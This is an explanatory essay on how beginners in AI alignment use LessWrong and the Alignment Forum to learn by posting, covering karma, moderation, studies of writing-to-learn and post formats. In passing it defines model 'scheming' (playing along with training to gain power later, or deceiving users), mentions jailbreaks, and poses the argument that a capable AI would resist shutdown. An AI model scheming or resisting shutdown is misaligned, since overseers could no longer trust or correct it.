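# Posting on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as practice for new alignment researchers

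## How the two forums work and who counts as a newcomer

AI alignment research tries to make powerful AI systems act in line with human values. Much of the discussion happens publicly on LessWrong, a general discussion forum, and the AI Alignment Forum, a smaller linked site for researchers. People who want to enter the field are often advised to post early, rough ideas on LessWrong and learn from the response. How well this works depends a good deal on who reads the two sites and how votes and moderators affect what they see.

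### LessWrong

LessWrong grew out of *Overcoming Bias*, a blog where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began writing in 2006 with the economist Robin Hanson and others. They wrote about how to bring one's beliefs closer to reality despite overconfidence and wishful thinking. According to the LessWrong team's *A Brief History of LessWrong* (2019), Yudkowsky moved to LessWrong, a new community site, in 2009 and seeded it with his daily essays. Readers call these essays, about 700 in all, the Sequences.

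LessWrong's official subject is rationality, which its moderators define in their *New User's Guide* (2023) as reasoning that tends to arrive at true beliefs and good decisions. According to the guide, one of Yudkowsky's ulterior motives for founding the site was to help people think about AI by improving their reasoning. The Sequences still shape what regular readers expect. The moderators compare the site to a mathematics conference, where everyone is assumed to know calculus. On LessWrong, people are assumed to know a set of ideas about evidence and probability. A regular who finds something very unlikely will often write "1% or lower" and expect others to be as specific.

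Activity on LessWrong fell so far in 2015 and 2016 that some users declared the site dead. In 2017 a team under Oliver Habryka took it over and rebuilt it on new code, with full-time developers instead of only volunteers. Accounts of the relaunch date differ by some months. The *Timeline of the rationality community* puts the open beta on 20 September 2017, but according to a later note on the site's original "About" page, the old version ran until March 2018.

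Habryka's team took on other projects, and in October 2021 he announced its new name, Lightcone Infrastructure. Lightcone is a registered American charity that pays for LessWrong mostly out of donations. In Lightcone's December 2025 fundraising post, Habryka listed both forums among its projects, along with a conference campus in Berkeley. Yudkowsky no longer helps run the site, though MIRI owns the lesswrong.com domain, according to the LessWrong team page.

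### The Alignment Forum

The LessWrong team launched the AI Alignment Forum in 2018 using LessWrong's code and database. The two sites share user accounts. Every post or comment on the Alignment Forum automatically appears on LessWrong, but a LessWrong post appears on the Alignment Forum only if a member or an administrator selects it.

The AI Alignment Forum's main public description is still its *Welcome & FAQ!* of August 2021, so the figures are old. At that time, several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, but only 50 to 100 people were members, who could post without review and promote other people's work. The forum team's rule of thumb is that anything a researcher would raise with a colleague in the lab is welcome, even without finished results.

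During the beta period, the team asked 34 early users how often they wanted to see different types of content, from 1 (about once a year) to 5 (a third of everything they see). New theoretical research scored highest at 4.4, followed by new machine-learning research at 4.2, informal discussion of research methods and background assumptions at 4.1, and attempts to explain or summarise existing work at 3.7. General forecasting of when advanced AI will arrive scored only 2.2. The sample was small and the field has changed a great deal since 2018, but the high scores for informal discussion and summaries fit the purpose of the site.

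In 2021, the AI Alignment Forum team argued that the field was "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers had not yet agreed on common methods or even on how hard the problem is. Researchers in such a field benefit from exchanging ideas quickly, and a forum is faster than publishing papers. A post goes up immediately, readers rather than referees rate it, and anyone can link to it. The team also wanted one place where new researchers could find the field's ideas.

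Habryka wrote in Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024) that in 2017 the field's core ideas spread mainly through private conversation with a few researchers. An outsider relying on public texts needed more than 200 hours to understand the field, if it was possible at all. By 2020, he wrote, 20 to 30 hours with the best LessWrong material gave many people a workable way in. These figures are his own estimates from a fundraising appeal.

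Particular cases are better evidence than the estimates. Paul Christiano, one of the field's best-known researchers, has his own alignment blog, yet he published one of his most influential essays, *What Failure Looks Like*, only on the Alignment Forum. In 2018 Alex Zhu, an independent writer, posted an FAQ about Christiano's research agenda. Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, has said that Zhu's post was the first thing that made him feel he understood the whole agenda, and that it was a major reason he came to work on it. Research journals publish little writing like Zhu's, which explains someone else's ideas.

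Habryka goes further and claims that most of the high-quality alignment research on LessWrong appears nowhere else. He gives no count, and "high-quality" is his judgement. Eli Rose, a grantmaker at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gave some outside support for a weaker claim when he described the two sites as the main place on the public internet for in-depth discussion of safety research agendas. Rose had worked on earlier grants to Lightcone, so he is well informed but not entirely detached.

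### Votes and visibility

Readers can upvote or downvote each post and comment, and the resulting score is its karma. The LessWrong team asks people in the site's FAQ (2019, with later updates) to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of. A user's karma is the sum of the karma on everything they have written.

Votes from users with more karma can add or subtract more points. Anyone can also hold down the button to cast a strong vote, which counts for more than an ordinary one. The FAQ doesn't list the exact weights but links to the source code. According to a reader's comment beneath the FAQ, an ordinary upvote has been worth at most two points since February 2020. A post with a score of 10 may therefore have been upvoted by ten people or five, or by even fewer if some cast strong votes.

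Comments have a score for agreement that is separate from karma. During an early trial, the LessWrong team gave the example of a reader who disagrees with a comment but finds that it raises interesting points, and who can now vote it up and mark disagreement at the same time. After trials such as the one in LessWrong's *Open Thread—Jan 2022*, the team turned the feature on for all new comment threads in June 2022. The EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement, later adopted the same feature and says that agreement votes on its own pages do not affect karma, sorting or visibility.

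Posts have no agreement score. The moderators ask voters to keep quality and agreement separate on posts too, but someone who posts to learn and gets negative karma cannot tell from the number whether readers thought the argument was wrong or thought the post was a waste of their time.

Posts that appear on both sites carry a second karma score, which LessWrong marks with an omega (Ω). Only users with voting rights on the Alignment Forum can change it, and their votes also count towards the ordinary score. An author can compare the two scores to get a rough idea of how the smaller group of established researchers received the post.

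Moderators also decide how prominently a post appears. A frontpage post has to be broadly relevant to the site's interests and likely to stay relevant over time, and it should explain more than it tries to persuade. Everything else is a personal blog post, including posts about current events, divisive topics and the community itself. Authors can also keep their own posts off the front page.

By default, the homepage's list of latest posts shows only frontpage posts. Readers can find the others by changing a setting, visiting the author's profile or the archive, or coming across a recent comment. The team welcomes posts on almost any topic, so a "personal" label doesn't mean a post has failed, but it does mean a smaller audience and probably fewer replies. The list ranks posts by recency and karma, using the same formula as the technology site Hacker News, so posts with few votes drop out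 of view sooner.

In 2025 Lightcone added a homepage feed of new and archived posts predicted to interest each reader. That December, Habryka called its algorithm "kind of janky" and thought it showed him too many old posts. The FAQ's description of the homepage predates the feed, so the site itself is a better guide to where a new post will appear.

### Two meanings of "newcomer"

In the strict sense, a newcomer is someone with few or no posts on the forum. A moderator must approve a newcomer's first submission before it appears, and moderators tend to watch the next few as well before they give what they call a more "full approval". After that, the person is an approved user, whose posts and comments go live without prior review.

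People also use "newcomer" loosely for anyone new to alignment research. "Beginner" is a better word for that person, because the two groups only partly overlap. Someone who has argued about economics on LessWrong for five years and took up alignment last month is a beginner with an approved account. A university researcher with a dozen AI safety papers who registers today is a newcomer, and a moderator will check their first comment like anyone else's.

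This can look insulting to the researcher, but the moderators often have little besides the text to go on. When the LessWrong team published a draft of its guide for comment, one reader pointed out that new users and LessWrong don't know each other, and that LessWrong doesn't know whether a new user has come to take part or to spam. The check determines whether an account may post freely, and it is a poor measure of research ability.

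Membership of the Alignment Forum is a further status that far fewer people hold. According to the FAQ, working professionally on alignment does not automatically earn it, "even if you are doing really great work". The team is likely to offer membership only after several existing members are excited about a person's work, partly because every member can promote other people's posts and so acts as a kind of curator.

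*The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021) is a researcher's public complaint about the forum's membership requirements. In August 2020 the researcher started a post summarising 70 recent papers on interpretable machine learning. Owen Shen joined as co-author, and they finished it the following April. The post appeared on the Alignment Forum, but the moderators still refused the researcher membership, after a process the researcher describes as long and opaque. The complaint gives only one side, but it does show that a person can have work posted on the Alignment Forum without being accepted as a member.

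### Posts as training exercises

A post is a training exercise when its main value is what the author learns from writing it and from the replies. Such a post can still be useful to others, as a clear summary often is, and many posts by experienced researchers teach their authors nothing.

Schools and universities rely on exercises of this kind, but a student essay usually has one reader, who is paid to read it. On a forum the readers are volunteers, apart from the moderator who checks a newcomer's first submission. If sixty people each spend ten minutes on a post, they spend ten hours in total, which may well be longer than the author took to write it. Some of them will find the post worth their time. The others have in effect given their time to the author's education, usually without knowing they would when they opened the post.

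The Alignment Forum's FAQ advises beginners to read some introductory material and then start "writing up some of your thoughts and sharing them on LessWrong to get feedback". It calls LessWrong the best current place for people without institutional connections to "skill-up". But in the guide for new LessWrong users, the moderators warn that they hold new users who write about AI to "particularly high standards", because so many people now arrive wanting to discuss it, and that they may reject contributions they don't find especially valuable. Beginners who follow the FAQ's advice will usually face these standards as soon as they submit a post.

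## What a beginner is supposed to learn by posting

People who tell beginners to post usually have four benefits in mind. Writing shows authors what they don't understand. Posting publicly puts their claims in front of people who will say when they are wrong. Readers also know of objections and earlier work that the author has missed. Finally, a good post can help its author find a mentor or a job. Advocates tend to present these benefits together, but a private document would provide some of them without using anyone else's time.

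### What each benefit depends on

Writing about a subject can expose gaps in understanding that the author didn't notice while reading, because the author has to decide what each term means and how one step leads to the next. In *Learning By Writing* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy and later moved to Anthropic, says this happens to him constantly. He finishes reading with the sense that he knows what he thinks, starts to write, and immediately notices that he doesn't.

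Many alignment terms cause this kind of trouble. In *Part 2*, one of a series of quick takes (short posts on a user's own page) about joining a research programme, a beginner noted that people use "scheming" in two senses. In the technical sense, a model schemes if it plays along with its training in order to gain power later. Casually, people also use the word for an agent, built from a finished model, that deceives its users. Someone can expect deceptive agents and still doubt that training produces schemers. A person who has only read about scheming may not notice the difference until they try to write a definition, which they could do as well in a private note as in a post.

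Publishing a claim helps because it fixes the wording where other people can see it. In conversation, someone who meets a counterexample can drift to a slightly different claim without noticing, but a reader of a post can quote the original sentence back. Publishing can help even before anyone replies, since authors who expect readers to check their work have a reason to look up a half-remembered result. A dated private note also preserves the wording, but an author working alone has no one to point out the errors they miss. In either case the claim has to be specific, because no experiment could count against a vague one such as "interpretability might help with deception."

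Readers can also supply things that the author didn't know to look for. An idea is hard to search for without knowing that it has a name, and in alignment the earlier discussion may be in an old forum comment. A friend or mentor can help with this in private, and language models increasingly can too. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote in September 2025 that researchers have much less excuse for repeating old work now that language models can search the literature. Because models tend to flatter, he suggests telling them that a friend wrote the text and wants brutal honesty. He thought this probably wouldn't work for finding flaws in a research argument but might be worth trying, and models have improved since. Experienced readers still have an advantage when an objection draws on something nobody wrote down.

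Commenters can do harm by giving too much help at once. In another quick take, the beginner who wrote *Part 2* imagined that Alice says she has started exercising, Bob explains everything she is doing wrong, and she stops. One reader replied that a third person, Carol, might want exactly those technical pointers, and that Bob may be unable to tell whether he is talking to an Alice or a Carol. People answering a stranger's first post have the same difficulty.

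The last benefit concerns reputation more than learning. Nanda says hiring managers are uncertain about applicants, who all want to look suitable, so they look for evidence that is hard to fake. He considers public research output the best credential, whether its author is in a prestigious doctoral programme or works alone. It can also help in finding a mentor, and he suggests emailing less famous researchers with a link to work that builds on theirs. A private document might be enough for such an email, but posting the work publicly also lets strangers find it.

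To learn quickly, a beginner should show people the argument they are least sure of while it is still rough. This conflicts with using posts as a credential, because an employer is more likely to be impressed if the beginner waits until the argument is good.

### How early to publish

Karnofsky's method begins with a claim that would be important if true. He reads the one to three most prominent pieces on each side, then writes down and defends a hypothesis long before he feels qualified to have one. Next he lists the weaknesses in his case, reads about whichever point seems most likely to change his mind, and revises the hypothesis or switches sides. He repeats this many times.

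His worked example is the claim that human life has gradually and consistently improved. He first wrote in support of it, using charts of the last few hundred years and evidence that hunter-gatherers were violent. When he looked for weaknesses, he noticed that all his charts came from books that might have left out unfavourable ones, and that he had ignored everything about hunter-gatherers except violence. So he tried arguing the reverse, that hunter-gatherers had got important things right and that agriculture put an end to them. He now thinks both versions are wrong.

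Writing early helps Karnofsky decide what to read. The question of whether life has improved splits into dozens of smaller ones, and someone who tried to understand both sides of each might never finish reading. Once he had written down his claim, he could see that looking further back in history mattered more than studying one more chart in depth.

But he publishes only at the end of this process. Once he can no longer easily find flaws in his own argument, he asks for feedback, first from people he knows and then from experts and the public. His essay is therefore good support for writing before one feels ready, but rather weak support for posting that early. It also describes the habits of one experienced investigator, who finds the process exhausting and says he ends up agreeing with conventional wisdom half the time. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Learning By Writing*, a reader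 looking into interpretability wondered whether the method works as well for unsolved problems as for forming an opinion about something that already exists. Another commenter had intended to try the method for two years but had not yet done so.

A former data scientist gave bolder advice on the EA Forum after spending, by their own account, about 75 hours on first steps in alignment. They recommended publishing there or on LessWrong to get feedback and drop bad ideas quickly. They thought beginners should write up their own ideas before summarizing other people's, to avoid producing bad summaries. They also suggested posting questions one is stuck on, partly because writing out a question sometimes answers it. The post is a useful record of what beginners tell each other, but 75 hours is about two working weeks, which is too short to find out whether posting helps. The writer also admitted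 to having many unpublished drafts.

Some people leave drafts unpublished because they fear looking foolish. Coafos, another EA Forum user, felt unwelcome after a first post and later told newcomers that the feeling is normal and that their tenth post will be better than their first. One person replied that they probably wouldn't have tried again if their first post had scored 3 karma instead of 20.

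Nanda gives the most detailed guidance, which concerns mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. He sorts research skills by how soon a beginner can find out whether they did well. This takes minutes or hours for running and debugging an experiment, days for writing up results, weeks for choosing what to work on, and months for coming up with good research ideas. He tells beginners to practise the skills with the fastest feedback first.

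In Nanda's plan, a beginner spends at most a month on the basics and then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, such as repeating a published experiment on a different model. After each project, they spend at least an hour reviewing what worked and what didn't. Nanda treats write-ups as optional at this stage. They become important when the beginner moves on to sprints of one or two weeks and publishes the ones that went well.

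Nanda, who has supervised more than 20 papers, says he has often understood an idea properly only after writing it up. Researchers can also discover while writing that they forgot to run an experiment. He lists a blog post, such as one on LessWrong, as the simplest kind of public write-up, though he thinks people overestimate how good their work must be for a preprint or a workshop paper. Anyone who finds publishing intimidating can begin with a private document for a few friends.

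A beginner following Nanda's advice would post after several weeks of experiments, and one following Karnofsky's would post after abandoning several drafts. The Alignment Forum team asks for less preparation, sending people to LessWrong after some introductory reading.

### Evidence from schools and colleges

Most tests of whether writing helps people learn have been done with schoolchildren. *The Effects of Writing on Learning in Science, Social Studies, and Mathematics* (Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay, 2020) combined 56 experiments and quasi-experiments with pupils in grades 1 to 12, roughly ages 6 to 18. The studies covered 6,235 pupils, according to *Learning through writing* (2023), a review by Clearing House Unterricht at the Technical University of Munich. Some pupils wrote about the material as part of their lessons, producing anything from brief notes to full arguments, while comparison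 groups wrote less or not at all.

Pupils who wrote scored 0.30 standard deviations higher on average than the comparison group (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.41), which means the average pupil who wrote did better than about 62% of that group. The Hechinger Report, in *Evidence increases for writing during math class*, called this a medium boost, while Natalie Wexler, in *The Writing Effect*, described the general effect as small and warned that the data can go both ways.

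Graham and colleagues left out studies in which one group had more teaching time or covered different content. Their result therefore helps a beginner decide whether to spend the next hour writing about a topic or studying it in another way. It is much less useful for deciding whether to spend that hour running an experiment.

The average may be somewhat too high. In Clearing House Unterricht's breakdown, the 31 experiments that assigned participants at random averaged 0.21, while the 25 quasi-experiments averaged 0.42. Writing activities that asked pupils to reflect on their own understanding averaged 0.40, compared with 0.15 for activities that didn't. Argumentative writing, probably the closest match to a forum post, averaged 0.42, but only seven studies tested it. None of these differences between types of study was statistically significant, but 0.21 is the safer guess because random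 assignment makes it less likely that the writing groups started with stronger pupils or better teachers.

An older meta-analysis points to an effect of about that size. Bangert-Drowns, Hurley and Wilkinson (2004), in *The effects of school-based writing-to-learn interventions on academic achievement*, examined 48 programmes and found a small positive effect. Each study compared the grades or test scores of students who did extra writing with those of students taught conventionally, according to *Studies on the Effectiveness of Writing-to-Learn Interventions*, Viechtbauer's documentation of their data. The students ranged from elementary school to college.

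In a standard statistical model of those data, the estimated average effect is 0.22 standard deviations, and the true effect varies between programmes with a spread of about 0.22 around that average. If the effects follow a normal curve, roughly one programme in six would have no effect on achievement or would lower it.

Bangert-Drowns and colleagues found larger effects in longer programmes and in those that prompted students to reflect on their own learning, and smaller effects in those with longer individual assignments. This mildly supports having beginners write several short pieces, each with a paragraph on what they still don't understand, instead of one long essay.

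Clearing House Unterricht also describes a single experiment that looks more like blogging. In 2004, Hand, Hohenshell and Prain had 73 tenth-grade pupils write a 500-word textbook article on a biotechnology topic for younger students. Two of the four classes then wrote a newspaper article developing the same ideas, while the other two did ordinary classwork such as copying from the board. The groups did equally well on a test after the first article. The pupils who wrote both articles scored 0.70 standard deviations higher than the others after the second article, and 1.09 higher eight weeks later.

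Both groups received feedback on their writing and had a chance to use it, so feedback alone probably doesn't explain the gap. But each group had only two classes, so one unusually good or bad class could account for much of it.

Some of this probably carries over to adults. Reviewers at Clearing House Unterricht say the effect occurs because putting material into words activates what pupils already know and helps them process and store new material. There is no obvious reason for this to stop at 18, and the older meta-analysis included college students. An adult who explains an established interpretability technique in writing can reasonably expect to remember it a little better.

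The studies are weaker evidence about posts on open problems. The pupils wrote about material that their teachers already understood, and then took a test on it. Alignment questions often have no known answer, and writing out a wrong argument can make it just as memorable as a right one. The pupils also had to write, whereas people choose to post on forums. Those who keep posting are likely to be the ones it suits, so their success is a poor guide to how posting would affect everyone else. A beginner who has a language model draft the post may skip the work that helped the pupils.

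The two meta-analyses support the claim that writing improves understanding, but neither compared public writing with private writing or looked at alignment beginners posting on a forum. Advocates such as Karnofsky and Nanda cite their own experience to support the further claim that publishing the result teaches more.

### Reasons for doubt

Richard Ngo, in *AGI safety career advice* (2023), tells junior researchers to assume that conceptual research is useless until it leads to code or proofs, which they will have to produce themselves. He partly exempts threat modelling (working out how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe), though he finds most of it too vague as well. He argues that senior researchers with hands-on experience may be able to step back and think at a high level, but that junior researchers who plan to work that way will predictably drift away from useful work. He has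 in mind work like an essay on why some alignment proposal must fail, which a beginner can write in a weekend.

One or two essays written as exercises don't have to be useful research. But a beginner whose essays get upvotes could keep writing them for a year and never learn to run an experiment.

Ngo's other advice is more favorable to writing. He wants researchers to guide their technical work by looking hard for the core reasons a direction might succeed, and a short post is a decent place to set those reasons out. He tells newcomers to AI governance to pick one topic and both read and write about it, and he thinks it plausible that someone with no background could advance the field's knowledge within six months. His objection therefore applies mainly to technical alignment posts that present an idea and go no further.

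This objection is probably stronger now than it was in 2023. Nanda noticed a striking improvement in the researchers he trains over just six months and attributed much of it to better language models, which he finds especially useful for coding. As trying an idea on a small model gets easier, beginners have less reason to publish the idea untested.

Another complaint is about what beginners pick up from the forum itself. In *Part 2*, the beginner who had joined a research programme described attitudes they had absorbed on LessWrong. One came from Yudkowsky's remark that he had worked out the dangers of AI from "the null string", meaning from no prior input. Another was the belief that most safety researchers avoid the hard problems and choose safe projects that guarantee a paper. A third was the belief that ordinary trial and error won't be enough for alignment.

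These attitudes had left the beginner with the impression that a serious person sits down alone and thinks about how to align a superintelligence. The beginner couldn't do that, so they did nothing or worked on things only loosely related to the problem. They changed their mind after watching alignment researchers rely heavily on earlier results and make modest improvements to them. They came to believe that the attitudes discourage scholarship, well-defined projects and learning from easier versions of a problem.

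One reader defended the criticised attitudes, arguing that academic standards for what is publishable haven't always matched what alignment needs, and that posting on LessWrong avoids this problem. The reader added that these attitudes don't stop people from reading earlier work while developing their own arguments, and that experiments aren't always possible. The beginner had already granted that the original arguments contained real insights, and said they were warning about bad interpretations they had made themselves.

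This is one person's experience, and it came more from reading the forum than from posting on it. But a beginner with that impression is likely to choose an enormous topic for a first post. This person recommended choosing one researcher, printing a dozen or more of that researcher's forum posts and reading them line by line, noting every new consideration. They had spent much of their first week in the programme doing this with Evan Hubinger's posts and realised that they could have done it at home.

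Publishing a view early may also make it harder to abandon. Karnofsky lists the temptation to "stick to my guns" among the hard parts of his method, and he faces it even before anyone else has read his work. An author who changes their mind after publishing may also disappoint readers who agreed, and if the post was partly meant to impress employers, they have to disown part of their record. Beginners may be especially at risk, since Nanda finds that they often become convinced of a research direction well before they can recognise a bad one.

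As a precaution, Karnofsky does most of his mind-changing in private before he publishes. When he feels unsure of one side, he tries arguing for the other, even if nothing has yet persuaded him he was wrong. He then treats publishing as a way to ask whether other people can find problems he couldn't. Someone who posts their first hypothesis skips these precautions. Nanda worries less about the mistake. He thinks it is often a good lesson to pursue an idea with great conviction once or twice and then find out it was wrong, especially in a project that lasts only a few days.

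People do announce changes of mind on LessWrong. The beginner who complained about its culture also posted a list of beliefs they had changed since joining the programme. But they didn't point to any earlier posts where they had defended the old beliefs, so the list doesn't show how hard it is to take back a published view.

How hard it is to admit a mistake probably depends on what the author published. Someone who reports that a known result failed on a new model, and later finds a bug in their code, can correct the post in a sentence. It is harder to back down after arguing at length that everyone else's approach to alignment is hopeless.

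## Choosing between a comment, a question, a quick take and a full post

On LessWrong, a beginner can write a comment on someone else's post, an entry in an open thread, a question post, a quick take or a full post. The form affects how much the author may later have to take back, who reads the piece, and how long readers need to give useful feedback. A question commits its author to very little, while a long essay can commit them to a dozen claims. A moderator checks a newcomer's first submission in any of these forms, so starting with a comment doesn't avoid the review.

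### Comments and open threads

A comment appears beneath the post it responds to and, for a short time, in the homepage's list of recent discussion. Most people who see it have just read the post, so the writer needn't explain the subject, and one sentence of disagreement can be enough. Replies are usually corrections or clarifications from the post's author or another commenter. Commenting is good practice in close reading, because other readers tend to notice when someone attacks a claim the post didn't make.

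LessWrong also runs a general open thread each season for anything that is "worth saying, but not worth its own post" (*Open Thread Autumn 2026*, 2026). Newcomers introduce themselves there and ask small questions. An entry reaches only people who open the thread and scroll through dozens of unrelated entries, though these readers sometimes include moderators. Writing an entry is practice in explaining an idea briefly to strangers.

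Questions in open threads get uneven replies. In the autumn 2026 thread, someone who couldn't program asked how to start using AI agents. One commenter described his own setup step by step, and another suggested a series of exercises. In *Open Thread Summer 2026* (2026), a newcomer asked whether a superintelligent "maximizer", an AI that pursues one goal without limit, would try to outlast the universe, and whether the idea had been discussed before. The main reply mostly argued that humans aren't maximizers, and it didn't mention any earlier discussion. In the autumn 2023 *Open Thread* (2023), a newcomer asked for earlier work on an interpretability method and for its likely pitfalls, and seems to have received no answer.

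Many regulars could answer the question about agents from daily experience, but answering the one about interpretability required reading a paper first, which is a lot to ask of someone skimming an open thread.

Authors can also use an open thread to find out whether a longer piece is ready. An independent researcher in Japan used the summer 2026 thread to outline a planned post about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training. A reader replied that they had "absolutely no idea" what two of the main phrases meant. Finding this problem took the reader only a minute or two, and it would have spoiled the whole essay. The researcher then explained one of the phrases with a conversation in which one person praises green apples, meaning a variety, and the other thinks they mean unripe ones. Moderators still rejected the full post, but the researcher wrote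 a different, shorter one that was published.

### The threads for basic AI questions

For about a year LessWrong also had threads only for questions about AI. In June 2022 Aryeh Englander opened an "all-dumb-questions-allowed" thread on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which drew more than 500 comments. The following month Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, and a user called plex began a series with the same purpose. *All AGI Safety questions welcome (especially basic ones)* said that uninformed questions were fine and that people needn't search carefully before asking.

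In the April 2023 *All AGI safety questions welcome* thread, someone who had taken an online machine learning course was surprised by how likely some people thought it was that AI would wipe out life on Earth. They assumed the community had worked out the argument and asked where to start reading. In 2023, moderators also began blocking first posts and comments that raised points covered in standard introductions, and directed the writers to these question threads.

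The series has since stopped. The organisers planned a thread roughly every month, but LessWrong's *AI Questions Open Threads* page lists only seven, from July 2022 to July 2023. The first drew 132 comments and the last drew 41.

In 2026, basic questions about AI belong in the general open thread, which ran in winter (*Open Thread Winter 2025/26*) and again in summer and autumn. The old AI threads let people ask without looking for an answer first, but the open thread's introduction makes no such exception. Ten minutes with a search engine or a language model will answer many basic questions and make the others easier to ask.

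### Question posts

The LessWrong team introduced question posts in December 2018. They appear among other recent posts and on a page that lists only questions, which *LW Update 2018-12-06* (2018) announced. Each question has a title, and answers go in a separate section from ordinary comments. The team wanted each answer to be complete enough that someone could read only the question and that answer.

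*Upcoming*, a preview of the question feature, gives three reasons for building it. First, people chose topics out of curiosity and had little idea whether anyone else cared, whereas a question shows that at least one person wants the answer. Second, the site's team thought that visitors arrived with a vague desire to learn and ended up just chatting. Questions would give them something definite to work on and help the site keep track of important unsolved problems. Third, the team wanted new users to find asking a question easier than writing a post. One member planned a smaller text box for questions so that people wouldn't feel they had to fill three pages.

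The EA Forum later adopted the question format. The EA Forum team's *Forum update new features seeking new moderators* argued that the person who sees that a question is important is unlikely to be the best person to answer it. This is true of many beginners, who may notice a gap in an argument because they haven't learned to overlook it, but be unable to fill it.

A few weeks after the Q&A launch, *Thoughts on Q&A so far?* included a complaint that the questions were either quite good or "stunningly mediocre".

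A question post reaches more people than an open thread entry, and specialists can spot it by its title. Karma is a poor measure of whether a question worked. LessWrong's *Basic Questions* page includes a January 2024 question about Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that favours simple explanations. It had only 7 points but 11 comments, which may be a good result for someone who wanted an explanation.

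Writing a question post teaches an author to decide in advance what would count as an answer. Readers could debate "Is interpretability useful?" indefinitely, but they could answer "Has anyone used interpretability to find a flaw in a model that ordinary testing had missed?" with one good example.

### Quick takes

Quick takes began as "shortform". For more than a year, some users had been creating a post under their own name and adding rough thoughts to it as comments. These were hard to find because most appeared only briefly in the list of recent discussion, as the LessWrong team noted in *How would you want to consume shortform posts*. The team launched an official version in August 2019, according to *LW Team Updates—September 2019* (2019).

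In *Shortform Beta Launch*, Raymond Arnold, one of the site's developers, defined shortform as writing that is short or took little time to write, including brainstorming. His Facebook posts ran three to five paragraphs, which was about right, but LessWrong's blank page made him feel he should write three pages. He also wanted somewhere to think aloud before he knew whether an idea was good or how to explain it. People who had followed his thinking could still help, and an entry sometimes grew into a major post.

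One user objected that this was the same as an open thread. The team replied that the mechanics were much the same, but that having your own page gives a greater sense of ownership. Only the owner can start an entry, according to the header of Kross's page, *NicholasKross's Shortform*. Entries also appear on two shared pages, one for quick takes and one for all posts.

Shortform was rather hidden for years. In June 2023 the EA Forum renamed its own version "quick takes" and moved it to the front page. agnestenlund explained in *agnestenlund's Quick takes* that the old version was tucked away and hard to read, and that most users didn't understand the name. LessWrong later adopted the name and made the feature more prominent too. A team member had thought this might end open threads, but three years later the site still has both.

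LessWrong's moderators now treat quick takes as frontpage material unless they decide to move one, whereas they sort full posts individually. A quick take written in fifteen minutes can therefore be surprisingly visible. It takes only a few minutes to read, but it has no title, so readers must start it to find out what it's about. Readers tend to respond with brief reactions and pointers to related work. Writing quick takes is practice in fitting one idea into a few paragraphs.

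### The dispute over newcomers and shortform

When the number of newcomers rose sharply in 2023, the LessWrong team publicly discussed how much to raise its standards. Arnold had considered for a while sending people whose work wasn't quite good enough to shortform. His colleague Ruby Bloom opposed this, wanting shortform to stay a place where established users could post rough thoughts freely. Bloom argued that someone who knows the basics and the site's habits has a decent chance of saying something valuable off the cuff, while some newcomers' most careful work isn't very interesting. Shortform entries also appeared in lists elsewhere on the site, so weak ones would be seen beyond their authors' pages.

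A commenter agreed with Bloom and went further, arguing that sending weaker writers to shortform could ruin it and that people should have to earn access. Shortform entries, unlike posts, have no titles to help readers decide what to skip. Votes should help instead, but good entries often had only 1 to 4 points, which made them hard to tell apart from the rest.

Others were less worried. One suggestion was to make it easier to subscribe to particular authors so that readers could ignore everyone else. A team member answered that this would take a lot of work, which could just as well go into improving how the site handled full posts. People who wanted to write posts might as well write them, since a post at least has a title and a table of contents.

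Bloom had the better argument, at least for shortform as it was then. The commenter's point about votes is weaker now, because some quick takes get many votes and readers can pick out the most popular. But quick takes are also more prominent, so a weak one wastes a few minutes of more people's time.

Moderators in 2026 seem to refuse weak first posts instead of moving them to quick takes. The researcher in Japan tried again with a shorter full post. Another newcomer, whose full post was "bounced", wrote in the summer 2026 thread that they thought this was fair and would read and join discussions before making claims. Neither mentioned being advised to use quick takes. Two cases can't establish a policy, but they fit Bloom's view. Approved users, including beginners, can write quick takes at any time.

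### Full posts

A full post suits an argument with several steps, or a result that readers can't judge without the method and the data. It takes the most time to read, but it can reach the largest audience if moderators put it on the front page. It also gives the most practice in organising material and deciding what to leave out. Authors often add an epistemic status, a line at the top about how confident they are and why.

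Effort doesn't guarantee replies. In the comments on the EA Forum post *A Forum post can be short*, one person complained that a link they had posted in five minutes got more engagement than their serious work. Another pointed out that long, careful posts usually interest only a small share of readers and so get fewer votes. A third thought this hardly mattered as long as most of that small group saw the post. For someone posting to learn, the third commenter is right, because three replies from people who know the subject are more useful than fifty votes. But those people need a title that shows the post is relevant to them.

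An author can also say what kind of reply would help. For its 2026 week of unpolished drafts, the EA Forum's *Draft Amnesty (2026)* (2026) page offered several lines for authors to paste at the top of their posts. For example, they could ask for comments that develop the idea and say that criticism won't be as useful yet, invite the usual constructive criticism, or tell readers to "fire away". A beginner can add a similar line to a LessWrong post at any time.

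### Three half-formed thoughts

#### A confusion about a known argument

Suppose a beginner reads that a capable AI would resist being switched off whatever its goal, since it can't achieve the goal while it's off. They think of a chess program, which is built to win but never stops anyone from closing the window. The usual answer is that the argument applies to systems that understand they can be switched off and can act to prevent it, and a chess program has no information about anything beyond the board.

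The best place for a beginner to ask a simple question about an argument is a comment on the post where they read it, if people are still discussing that post, and otherwise the open thread. Someone who knows the answer can give it in two sentences. A question post would reach many people who already know the answer, but probably wouldn't produce a better one. In a quick take, the beginner would be tempted to turn the question into a claim, such as "the shutdown argument ignores chess programs", and would then have to defend it.

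A full post would be worse, because the author would have to pad two sentences of confusion with a theory of why everyone else had missed the point. If it were also their first submission, moderators could well reject it for raising something that introductory texts already cover.

#### A small experimental result

For example, a computer science student in Pennsylvania posted in the summer 2026 thread about training a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the next character in texts by Nietzsche. The student then looked for an induction head, a part of the network that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. One candidate had a much higher copying score than the others, and it held up when the student swapped the content.

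The result appeared in the middle of an introduction that also asked which area of interpretability to study and whether a reading plan was sensible. It seems to have received no reply. Readers who could have checked the result had to find it first, and the questions invited career advice.

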